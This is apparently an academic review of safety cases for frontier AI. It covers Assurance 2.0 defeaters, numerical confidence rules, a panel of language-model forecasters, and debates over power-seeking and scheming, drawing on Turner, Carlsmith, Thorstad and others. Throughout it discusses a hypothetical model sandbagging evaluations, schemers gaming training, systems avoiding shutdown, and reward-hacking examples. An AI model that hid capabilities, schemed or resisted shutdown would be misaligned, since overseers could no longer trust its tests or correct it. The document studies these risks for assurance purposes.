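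### Four perspectives on a finished argument

Bloomfield and Rushby judge a case from four perspectives, two of which concern its support and two its weaknesses:

- Logical soundness: the claims connect properly down to evidence or stated assumptions, and human reviewers agree that the justification for every step is good.
- Probabilistic assessment: the reviewers estimate how strongly the argument supports the top claim.
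- Dialectical examination: developers and reviewers attack the argument with defeaters and record what happens.
- Residual risks: the developer shows that the doubts still standing are too minor to matter.

Bloomfield and Rushby estimate probabilities for arguments only after judging them sound, because calculating a probability is a poor way to discover a missing premise. The estimate is optional, and they use it mainly to compare arguments and decide where more effort would help.

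### The rules for a defeater

Anyone can attach a defeater to any part of the argument. It affects the claim it points to, or, if it points to evidence or an argument step, the claim directly above. Each claim in the case is true, false or unsupported, and the status of the defeater determines what happens to the claim:

| Status of the defeater | Meaning | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nobody has shown whether the doubt is right | Unsupported |
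| Sustained | A sound argument shows that the doubt is right | Unsupported until the developer revises the argument or the system |
| Refuted | A sound argument shows that the doubt is wrong | The same as if nobody had raised the doubt |
| Accepted as a residual doubt | The developer has not refuted it but has justified its risk as insignificant | The same as if the developer had refuted it |

A larger claim is true only if all its smaller claims and its side-claim are true, and otherwise it is unsupported. One open defeater at the bottom of the argument therefore leaves every claim on the path above it unsupported, including the top claim, however good the rest of the evidence is. This holds even if there is no evidence for the defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues allow a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", although someone must later make it more specific or dismiss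 it.

A sustained defeater normally leaves a claim unsupported, not false. If the scoring program in the test of M was faulty, the developer has lost the evidence that M failed, but M may still be unable to do X. Even when a claim is false, the higher-level claim it was meant to support may still be true.

The three defeaters from the M example now have different outcomes. The doubt about the scorer points to the test records, and the testers have refuted it by reading the transcripts. The doubt about the tools that customers will have points to the top claim. If the testers repeat the test with those tools and M succeeds, they have sustained the defeater, and the developer must remove the tool that let M succeed from the product or give up the claim. After removing the tool, the developer can mark the defeater "addressed", which keeps it in the file as a comment.

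The sandbagging defeater to the side-claim is still open, so the side-claim is unsupported, and so is the claim that M cannot do X. The developer could have reported progress on two doubts out of three under eliminative argumentation, but under Assurance 2.0 the case is unfinished.

The developer can attack the defeater in turn, just as the mother's dementia undermined the claim about the twin. Suppose a critic supports the sandbagging defeater with two premises: M can tell when someone is testing it, and M has a reason to hide what it can do. The developer might show that M cannot recognise tests. Bloomfield and colleagues' general description suggests that this would refute the defeater, but their detailed rules are stricter. An ordinary defeater can only leave its target unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks the claim it attacks. To clear the side-claim, the developer has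 to show that M was not sandbagging, for example with strong evidence that further training uncovers no hidden ability. A critic may then object that M resisted the training, and the same rules apply to that objection.

Under these rules, a conceptual argument for scheming can block a safety case even if it is wrong, as long as reviewers find the doubt it raises credible and nobody has refuted it.

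The developer's other option is to accept the doubt as residual. The developer must then show that the risk of having misjudged the doubt, which combines the likelihood of misjudgment with its worst consequences, is below a threshold for concern. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these risks into four levels. A "significant" risk is above the threshold, so the developer cannot accept it. A "minor" risk is below the threshold, but many of them could add up. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks software might be tolerable where a hundred would not be. Minor risks are "manageable" if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold. Risks are "negligible" if even many of the same kind would not matter together. Only manageable and negligible risks may remain in the finished case.

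A wrong judgement about M could have severe consequences, since customers would have a capable hacking system that its developer believed to be harmless. To accept the sandbagging doubt, the developer would have to argue that sandbagging is very unlikely. Ordinary test results cannot establish that, so at least part of the argument would probably have to be conceptual.

### Eliminative arguments inside positive ones

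A developer using Assurance 2.0 normally builds a positive argument for the top claim and then tests it with defeaters. Once the developer has refuted the defeaters, a reader could ignore them all and still have a complete argument. This is not true of a wholly eliminative case, because its argument consists entirely of refuted defeaters.

Bloomfield and colleagues fit eliminative arguments into their method with an "exact defeater", the precise negation of the claim it attacks. In their example, the claim is that a newly installed electric light works, and the exact defeater is that it does not. The only support for the claim comes from refuting this defeater. To do that, the developer lists the possible faults, such as a bad bulb, switch or wiring, and rules out each one. Because the claim and the defeater are opposites, refuting the defeater shows that the claim is true, while sustaining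 it shows that the claim is false, not just unsupported.

The analyst joins the possible faults with "or", because any one of them would stop the light working. In a positive argument, the analyst usually joins the smaller claims with "and", as in "the bulb works, the switch works and the wiring works".

In a longer version of the example, an electrician argues that the light works because the bulb, switch and wiring all do, with the side-claim that nothing else needs considering. A critic objects that these parts may work today but fail soon. The electrician answers part of the objection by showing that the bulb is a long-lasting LED. Nobody has yet examined how long the switch and wiring will last, so the defeater stays open and the top claim stays unsupported. Although nobody has proved the doubt, Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the critic has found a real omission, and they improve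 the case by revising the claim to say that the light will keep working for a specified time.

Bloomfield and Rushby let developers use either approach but prefer positive arguments, because they want an assurance case to explain why the system has the property claimed for it. A list of eliminated faults need not contain such an explanation. For model M, a developer making a positive case might identify the skill that M lacks and explain why its training did not supply it. That would be much more informative than the 50 failures, but much harder to write for current models.

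### Counter-cases

Besides attaching individual defeaters, critics can build what Bloomfield and Rushby call a counter-case, a full assurance case for the negation of the top claim. A separate team might argue that M can do X, choosing its own evidence and structure. The team might give M better tools, train it on similar tasks, or look for signs in the transcripts that M understood more than its results suggest.

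The team has an advantage over the developer, because it needs only one strong defeater to establish its conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to computer security, where an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability while the defender has to guard against them all. Even a team that fails to show that M can do X may find a doubt that the developer has to answer.

The team's independence also has a drawback: if it organises its argument quite differently from the developer's, it may raise objections that do not bear on the original case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the team start from the existing case and invert it, looking for doubts about the developer's claims and arguing for the doubts the developer considers settled. In 2020 they wrote that they had yet to evaluate counter-cases in practice. Reviewers have since written some against Google DeepMind's argument about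 scheming.

### Opaque models

It may be impossible for any case for a modern AI model to meet the standard. Rushby considers the standard realistic for conventional systems, where engineers can work through the possibilities systematically, and he regards its difficulty as a virtue. But he concedes that this approach only works if people can know and list the possibilities, and that machine learning produces software whose internal structure is opaque.

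Testing cannot easily make up for the lack of understanding. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of airliners, which should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. Without other information, a system that has run for n hours without failing has only about a 50% chance of running another n hours without failing. Engineers would need around 115,000 years to support the airliner figure by testing alone. They certify aircraft much sooner because they understand almost completely how the aircraft work, which already gives them good reasons to expect few faults.

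Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider that degree of understanding infeasible for AI. They propose trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that guard it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply engineers' experience with systems such as aircraft flight control to AI safety frameworks, and they first ask what the system is. In an October 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they call the alignment of opaque models "an intractable problem" and urge developers to write assurance cases for whole systems instead.

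In effect, they recommend control arguments over alignment arguments. Suppose a company runs M behind a conventional program that blocks every connection to outside networks. The company could then argue that M will not break into anyone's network even if it knows how, and the 50 failures would no longer matter. This is an improvement, because engineers understand the blocking program. But M might find a flaw in it, and the chance of that depends on M's skill at finding flaws, which the sandbagging doubt was about. The company would have to show that the program would work against a model much more capable than M appears to be.

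Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that guarding gets harder as AI does more of the work. A conventional program can check some outputs, but others need a second AI system. Bloomfield and Rushby want that system to differ from the main one and to be demonstrably more reliable. They admit that even specifying correct behaviour is difficult for general-purpose agents that write software or handle correspondence. Their approach therefore offers a way to use an opaque model for some purposes without trusting it, but it does not show how a developer could meet the standard for a claim about the model itself, and they give little reason to expect that anyone can.

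### Who decides what is credible

Like eliminative argumentation, the standard relies on people to judge which doubts are credible. Rushby considers the worry that reviewers could use it to raise endless imaginary objections, but replies that it helps to exclude them. A case nearing completion already records answers to the serious objections, so the developer can quickly show that a further objection is already answered, irrelevant or mistaken. He also accepts that the final decision is "a purely human judgment".

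This reply is convincing when reviewers share a body of experience, as aircraft engineers do, but it does not resolve the disagreement over scheming. The rules would allow one reviewer to accept the sandbagging doubt as residual and another to keep the case open for years.

In their position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby describe existential threats from AI, such as the takeover of society, as remote and as a distraction from nearer harms. They argue that current technology is a long way from real intelligence, and that humanity owes its power more to cooperation and culture than to intelligence. They also say that an existential threat would call for massive assurance even at a low probability, so it matters a great deal how remote the threat is. The two-page paper gives no evidence for its forecast about the technology. In an Assurance 2.0 case, that forecast would be an assumption to which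 a reviewer could attach a defeater.

The method cannot settle such a disagreement, but it can make the disagreement harder to hide. If a developer accepts the doubt about sandbagging as residual, the case has to include the reasons for thinking sandbagging is unlikely, and a reviewer can challenge any that seem weak.

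## Confidence arguments and numerical confidence

A safety case can still be wrong after its defeaters have been addressed, and whoever decides whether to release the system needs to know how likely that is. The top-level claim seldom helps, because it is usually an unqualified statement such as "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how much confidence that claim could warrant.

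### The claim and confidence in the claim

A claim can include a probability, which is easy to confuse with confidence in the claim. Barrett and colleagues use the analogy of a weather forecaster who says tomorrow will be sunny. If one in twenty of her sunny forecasts has been wrong, she can be 95% confident in this one. The 95% describes how reliable her forecasts are. If she instead forecast a 70% chance of sun, the 70% would be part of her claim, and people could still ask how far to trust that claim.

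Suppose the developer of model M claims that the chance of M causing a serious network breach in a year is at most one in a thousand, and a reviewer is 90% confident in that claim. If the claim is false, the chance of a breach could be anything up to certainty. The reviewer can therefore conclude only that the overall chance is at most about 10% (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009). Almost all of that 10% comes from doubt about the argument, so changing the claim to one in a million would barely lower it.

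Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, call a probability stated in a claim "internal" and an assessor's confidence in the claim "external". They recommend that a developer who wants to show that a system rarely fails put the failure rate in the top claim and argue for it there. Developers in some industries can also appeal to a standard. For aircraft software, meeting the strictest level of the industry's guidelines counts as suitable for a failure probability of one in a billion. Frontier AI has no such standard, so its developers have to decide how much assurance is enough.

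### A separate argument for confidence

Confidence can be expressed as an argument instead of a number. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed dividing a safety case into two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its parts, and everything in it must have a direct role in how the developer controls a hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument.

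Hawkins and colleagues were reacting to safety cases that mixed the safety argument with the confidence argument. Writers included anything that might bear on safety, often "just in case", so the arguments were long and rambling, and missing steps were easy to overlook. Hawkins and colleagues note that Haddon-Cave's report on the Nimrod described many of the same problems.

The two arguments meet at "assurance claim points", which the developer marks on the links in the diagram of the safety argument. There are three kinds, one for each kind of thing that a safety argument takes for granted:

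- Inference: for example, that the system is safe if the developer has dealt with both of the hazards listed.
- Context: that the list of hazards is the right one for this system and free of mistakes.
- Evidence: that the results of a stress test are enough to show that a component can withstand the specified forces.

For each assertion, the developer has to persuade a sceptical reader that there are grounds for it, that the developer has identified the remaining gaps in knowledge, and that these gaps are too small to cause concern. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an assurance deficit. A reviewer can also use these deficits to decide where to look for evidence against the system. For example, if nobody has analysed a program for infinite loops, the reviewer can ask how likely an analysis would be to find one.

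A doubt about method belongs in the confidence argument. In the stress test example, a reader may ask whether this type of test suits the claim and whether the testers followed the procedure. Neither question is about the component's strength. The doubt about the faulty scorer in the test of model M would also go there, on the link between the 50 failures and the claim they support. So would the doubt about sandbagging, since a model does no direct harm by holding back in a test.

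However, scheming is also a hazard, so the conceptual argument that M may scheme is relevant to both halves of the case. A team that works on only one half could miss the connection. Assurance 2.0 makes this mistake less likely by keeping such doubts in the main argument, attached to side-claims, but this makes the main argument longer.

Hawkins and colleagues wrote their confidence arguments in words and left the numbers to people who thought numbers would add something.

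### Weighing the evidence

An obvious number to use is the probability that a claim C is true given the evidence E, written P(C|E). But P(C|E) can be high simply because the claim was likely before anyone collected the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend confirmation measures, which express how much difference the evidence makes. One of these is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

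P(E|C) / P(E|not C)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is irrelevant. I. J. Good and Alan Turing used the logarithm of this ratio when breaking codes in the Second World War. Other measures include:

- Keynes: log [P(C|E) / P(C)]
- Eells: P(C|E) − P(C)
- Kemeny and Oppenheim: [P(E|C) − P(E|not C)] / [P(E|C) + P(E|not C)]

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a standard example from psychology that shows how these measures differ from P(C|E). One person in a hundred has a disease. A test detects every case, but is also positive for 10% of healthy people. If C is the claim that someone has the disease and E is a positive result, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.1 = 10. In a group of 1,000 people, all 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are healthy would test positive, so P(C|E) is 10/109, or about 9%. Eells's measure is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08, Keynes's is 0.96 in base-10 logarithms, and Kemeny and Oppenheim's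 is 0.9 / 1.1 = 0.82. A positive result is strong evidence for the disease, even though a person who tests positive probably doesn't have it.

Confidence in a claim can also be high when the evidence for it is weak. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, imagine a program that passes its tests 98.53% of the time if it is correct and 33.07% of the time if it is not, a likelihood ratio of only about 3. A program that passes is still 99.49% likely to be correct, because they assume it was about 98.5% likely to be correct before testing.

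For model M, let C be the claim that M cannot do X and E the record of 50 failures. A model that cannot do X is certain to fail, so P(E|C) is 1. Suppose a capable M has a 20% chance of sandbagging and otherwise succeeds in about half its attempts. Without sandbagging, it would almost never fail 50 times in a row, so P(E|not C) is 0.2 and the likelihood ratio is 5. The ratio already reaches 4.98 after ten failures, and further failures cannot raise it above 5. If the probability of sandbagging were 1%, the limit would be 100, but the test provides no way to tell which probability is closer to the truth.

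Bloomfield and Rushby also derive a rule for adding a second item of evidence, E2, to a first item, E1. The new item multiplies the probability of the claim, C, by P(E2|C and E1) / P(E2|E1), which is large only if E2 would be surprising given E1 alone. For example, a 51st failure after 50 others would add little because it would already be expected.

They don't require reviewers to calculate any of these measures, which can disagree about which of two items of evidence is stronger.

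### Two rules for combining confidence

A case also needs a method for propagating confidence through the argument (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025). In Assurance 2.0, a larger claim follows only if all its smaller claims and its side-claim are true. In 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby gave two ways to calculate confidence in the larger claim C from confidence in the smaller claims S1 to Sn and the side-claim W. Doubt here means one minus confidence.

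- Product rule: conf(C) = conf(W) × conf(S1) × … × conf(Sn)
- Sum of doubts: conf(C) ≥ 1 − [doubt(W) + doubt(S1) + … + doubt(Sn)]

The product rule assumes that the claims are independent, meaning that finding one false would not change the probability of the others. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from one gives a minimum confidence that holds however the claims are related, although Barrett and colleagues say this method also assumes independence. If the doubts add up to more than one, the minimum is zero.

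Small doubts add up quickly under both the product rule and the sum of doubts. With 99% confidence in each of three smaller claims and a side-claim, confidence in the larger claim is 96%. Bloomfield and Rushby repeat this step until the argument is four levels deep and rests on 256 items. With 99% confidence in every item, the product rule gives less than 8% confidence in the top claim, and the sum of doubts gives zero.

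### A cyber-misuse argument in numbers

Barrett and colleagues, at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, applied both rules to part of a published template for arguing that a model is unable to cause harm through cyberattacks. Developers cannot test a model for types of attack that nobody understands yet, so the template relies on detecting new attacks after release and withdrawing the model if necessary. The claim they examined is that this would take at most seven days. They split it into three smaller claims, each of which needs some evidence and a side-claim, and assigned hypothetical confidences:

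| Smaller claim | Evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer updates the safety case within five more days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within one more day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The seventh component, with a confidence of 0.8, is a side-claim that these steps follow one another without delay. The product rule gives an overall confidence of 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 17%. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives a confidence of zero.

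They then asked how much confidence p each component would need for the whole fragment to reach 95%:

- Product rule: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927
- Sum of doubts: 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 0.9929

Both come to about 99.3%, because a total doubt of 5% split across seven components leaves about 0.7% for each. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult to achieve. One component, for example, depends on whether executives would take a model offline within a day despite the cost. The fragment is only a small part of a full safety case, whose components would need even higher confidence.

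The product calculation assumes that the components are independent, and both calculations join them with "and". Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget might support all three stages, so the stages may not be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby later revisited this example and argued that multiplying is still correct, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. Their result is 21.8% because they leave out the final side-claim.

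A bigger problem seems to be that the calculation requires the developer to meet all three deadlines, which is harder than meeting the overall one-week deadline. If the developer updates the safety case in two days instead of five, monitoring can take three extra days to detect the attack and the model will still be offline within a week. The true probability could therefore be well above 17%.

### A panel of language models

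A safety case would need real estimates, which Barrett and colleagues tried to get with a version of the Delphi method. In this method, experts give estimates, see a summary of the panel's answers, and revise their own. Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist and futurist. It had up to five rounds to reach a consensus. The final estimate was an average that gave more weight to panellists whose answers varied less between rounds.

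They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about events after the model's training data ended. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the site's forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. They then used the panel to estimate the probabilities of eight defeaters in the cyber-misuse template. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The other was 19%, for the defeater that a model might scheme and get around the fine-tuning meant to reveal its abilities.

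The estimates varied little when Barrett and colleagues ran the panel ten times, so the method is repeatable, but 19% could still be inaccurate because 50 copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. The Metaculus questions had known answers to check the estimates against, and no such record exists for scheming. A bare percentage is also harder for a reviewer to challenge than the premises of a conceptual argument. If a developer accepted the 19% figure, neither rule would allow more than 81% confidence in a case that needed this defeater to be wrong.

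### Which defeater to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues also suggest an order for dealing with defeaters. The developer starts with those that threaten the logic of the argument, for example by attacking a reasoning step. Next come those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument if they proved correct. The developer ranks the rest by a score:

(w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

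Probability is the chance that the defeater is correct, and impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the developer refuted the defeater. Effort is a rating from 0 to 1. The developer chooses the three weights.

Barrett and colleagues compare two doubts about the seven-day claim, with every weight set to 1. The doubt that new attacks can go undetected for weeks scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. The doubt that managers under pressure would not follow the shutdown procedure scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the developer should investigate undetected attacks first. The impact figures, 0.08 and 0.03, are so small that they hardly affect the result, and the paper advises developers to check how much the ranking depends on the weights.

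The sandbagging doubt about model M would be addressed first because it attacks an inference. Ranked by score alone, it could easily come last, since it would take a lot of work to resolve and the panel considered scheming unlikely.

### Objections and replies

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 techniques for calculating confidence. When they altered the inventors' examples, every technique could produce implausible results. The inventors had usually illustrated their techniques with examples rather than testing them in controlled experiments or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to field a critical system.

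Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative information to a single number. The interviewee with a positive view had used Bayesian networks, which model how claims depend on one another, and found that experts could give useful estimates.

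Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the 12 techniques fail because their inventors want them to measure confidence in an argument and also detect whether it is sound. Assurance 2.0 avoids this because reviewers check soundness first. Bloomfield and Rushby add that words can also mislead people, as when decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But they admit that numbers have misled people as well. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on risk estimates that were far too low while engineers worried about how the rocket's seals would perform in the cold.

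In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use. They had found that both rules make confidence in the top claim very low and take little account of how the argument is built. They now ask the analyst to choose a rule according to how the smaller claims are related. The choice makes a large difference, as they show with three claims whose confidences are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

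| Relation between the smaller claims | Rule | Confidence in the larger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| Independent, and all of them necessary | Product | 0.61 |
| Each covers a separate and equal share of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| Each independently removes doubts about the same claim | Product of doubts | 0.997 |

Bloomfield and Rushby say that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect the new method. Treating different arguments differently is more sensible. But if the same three numbers can give either 55% or 99.7%, the result depends heavily on the analyst's judgement about how the claims are related.

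That judgement is especially difficult if a model may be scheming. Suppose two tests of M each leave a 10% doubt about whether M can do X. If the doubts are independent, the combined doubt is their product, 1%. If both doubts are that M was sandbagging, M probably sandbagged in both tests or neither, so the combined doubt stays close to 10%.

Averaging can also hide a serious doubt. If an analyst decides that scheming accounts for 5% of the total risk, a case with no answer to scheming can still reach 95% confidence. The analyst would need to justify the 5% well, and at present much of that justification would have to be conceptual.

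Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute values, and comparing arguments seems the most defensible use for these numbers. Reviewers can do this without agreeing on a probability of sandbagging, because each can try several values. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking it 50% likely that M can do X. If there is a 1% chance that a capable M would sandbag, the 50 failures make it 99% likely that M cannot do X. If the chance is 20%, they make it only 83% likely.

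## The arguments that AI systems will seek power or scheme

Any estimate of the probability that model M is sandbagging needs support, and most of the available support comes from conceptual arguments. People who disagree about these arguments can misunderstand each other, because "AI systems may scheme" could mean that scheming is possible, that it is likely, or that a test would fail to reveal it.

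### Power as a means to other goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that very different AI systems would develop some of the same drives. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this idea, called instrumental convergence, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain means because those means help with so many goals. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the usual list: self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and more resources. Even an agent whose only goal was to calculate digits of π would have a reason to acquire more hardware and remove anything that might switch it off.

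Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's statement runs two claims together. He calls them Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit:

- Goal Realization: certain means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those means.

Goal Realization can be true while Goal Pursuit is false, because agents usually care about several things. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people want some money but very few want to rule the world, so anyone predicting a catastrophe needs an even stronger claim. Thorstad calls this Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity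 permanently.

This objection is compatible with Goal Realization, but it shows that predicting an agent's behaviour also requires a premise about what else the agent cares about, and how much. However, a developer should also worry about failures far less severe than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. If M broke into a company's servers to get more computing power, that would be a serious failure even if M had no interest in controlling anyone.

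*Instrumental Divergence*, by Gallow, asks what an agent would tend to choose if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as randomly selected. Gallow finds that such an agent tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and keep more options open. But keeping options open does not necessarily mean taking over. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Gallow thinks an argument for dangerous power-seeking has to say more about what the agents are like.

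In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin challenges an earlier step in the argument. The claim that power promotes most goals requires an account of what it means to promote a goal, and he argues that the existing accounts he examines do not support the dangerous version of the instrumental convergence thesis.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney partly defends the idea that power is a convergent goal, but he thinks it often fails to predict what an agent will do. Suppose an agent can choose either a large budget or the authority to approve its own software updates. Neither option clearly gives it more power, so knowing that it favours power does not help to predict its choice. Tarsney argues that the idea becomes more useful for prediction if agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because that would be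 worth more than the alternatives for many more goals. If he is right, a model's behaviour in ordinary situations may be a poor guide to what it would do with such an opportunity.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument using Markov decision processes, which are simplified models of choice. In these models, an agent takes actions to move between a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible, with later rewards discounted at a chosen rate.

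An invented example shows why most optimal policies avoid shutdown. A robot can switch itself off permanently, or it can go through a door and settle in either room A or room B. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three outcomes, and shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them. Going through the door is optimal in the other four. If there were 99 rooms behind the door, going through it would be optimal in 99% of cases.

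Turner and colleagues prove something similar for a large class of environments. Roughly, if one action leads to a set of possible futures that contains a relabelled copy of the futures available after another action, the action with more futures is optimal for at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards. Shutdown usually leads to only one future, so it usually loses. They define the power of a state s as follows:

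Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount rate, and when it is close to 1 the agent weights distant rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones. V\* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

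Power here means the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A robot that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

The theorems are about optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave extending them to the policies that real systems learn for future work. They also conjecture, without proving it, that agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

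Thorstad objects to that last step because an agent can avoid shutdown without disempowering anyone. It may want to keep its options open so that it can save whales, and the mathematics does not distinguish this from wanting to rule the world.

He also describes a trick that seems to defeat the theorems. The designer replaces the single off state with a "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If the robot had ten Dreamland states to choose from and only two rooms behind the door, Dreamland would be optimal in ten cases out of twelve. Either this is an easy solution to the problem of shutdown, or a sensible agent would treat all ten states as more or less the same, in which case we can predict little about its behavior from the number of states on each side.

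Thorstad's remaining objection seems the most damaging. The theorems describe what happens under most ways of shuffling an agent's values, but developers do not choose values by shuffling them. In his example, he assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he avoided becoming one by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her would increase the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

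A defender could reply that training is imprecise, and that if a developer misses the intended goal, more of the possible errors would produce a system that avoids shutdown than one that accepts it. This is reasonable, but it depends on how errors in real training are distributed, which Turner and colleagues do not model. Thorstad expects many of his objections to apply to later theorems that build on their work.

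### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the full argument for a catastrophe by 2070. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so it is legitimate to multiply them:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over humans | 65% | 65% |
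| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with effects on the scale of a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
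| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith called his total of about 5% highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Raising the probabilities of premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 60%, and of premise 4 from 65% to 80%, would increase the original total to about 14%. The total is a forecast about the whole world, so it does not give the probability that any particular model will seek power. Premises 3 and 4 are the most relevant to a developer because they concern what training produces and how the resulting system behaves.

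People usually defend premise 3 by pointing to two ways training goes wrong. Developers may reward something that only approximates what they want. In one experiment Thorstad describes, an agent rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view put a bucket over its head so it could not see them. Alternatively, a system may learn a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but when it moved to an environment with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

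Thorstad accepts these examples but doubts that they scale up to anything catastrophic, since many involve very simple systems. Language models understand a great deal about what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

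One conversation is weak evidence about how a model would act over several days of unsupervised work. A scheming model would also give the same reply as an honest one, so the conversation tests whether the model can recognise the right answer but not whether it would act on it, which is what premise 3 concerns.

### The argument for scheming

Carlsmith examines that possibility in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He starts with a broader category called training gamers, which are systems that understand how developers are training them and try to get a high reward for that reason. Some training gamers simply want reward. Schemers are training gamers that want high reward as a way of gaining power later, for themselves or for other AIs. A model has to meet three conditions to be a schemer in this sense:

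- It has situational awareness, so it knows what it is and how its training works.
- It cares about what happens after the current episode, which is the stretch of activity that training directly rewards.
- It aims for reward because it expects this to help it gain power later.

Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming that developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme. A schemer might, for example, perform well in training because it expects this to get it deployed with its goals intact.

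One of his two main reasons for taking scheming seriously is a counting argument. If performing well in training is a good way to gain power, then a model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to perform well, whether it wants to make paperclips, prove theorems or protect whales. The non-scheming goals that would lead to equally good performance are much more specific, so more of the goals that fit the training results are schemers' goals.

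Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction elsewhere in machine learning. A large neural network has far more ways to memorise its training examples and fail on new ones than to learn the underlying pattern. Counting them would suggest that such networks almost always fail on new examples, but in practice they often do well. Training favours some solutions over others, so the number of each kind is a poor guide to which kind training will produce.

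The post *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of counting arguments, which depend on there being no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Belrose and Pope have in effect shown that this condition can fail badly. The power-seeking theorems are weak at the same point, because counting reward functions requires assuming that training does not strongly favour the ones that accept shutdown.

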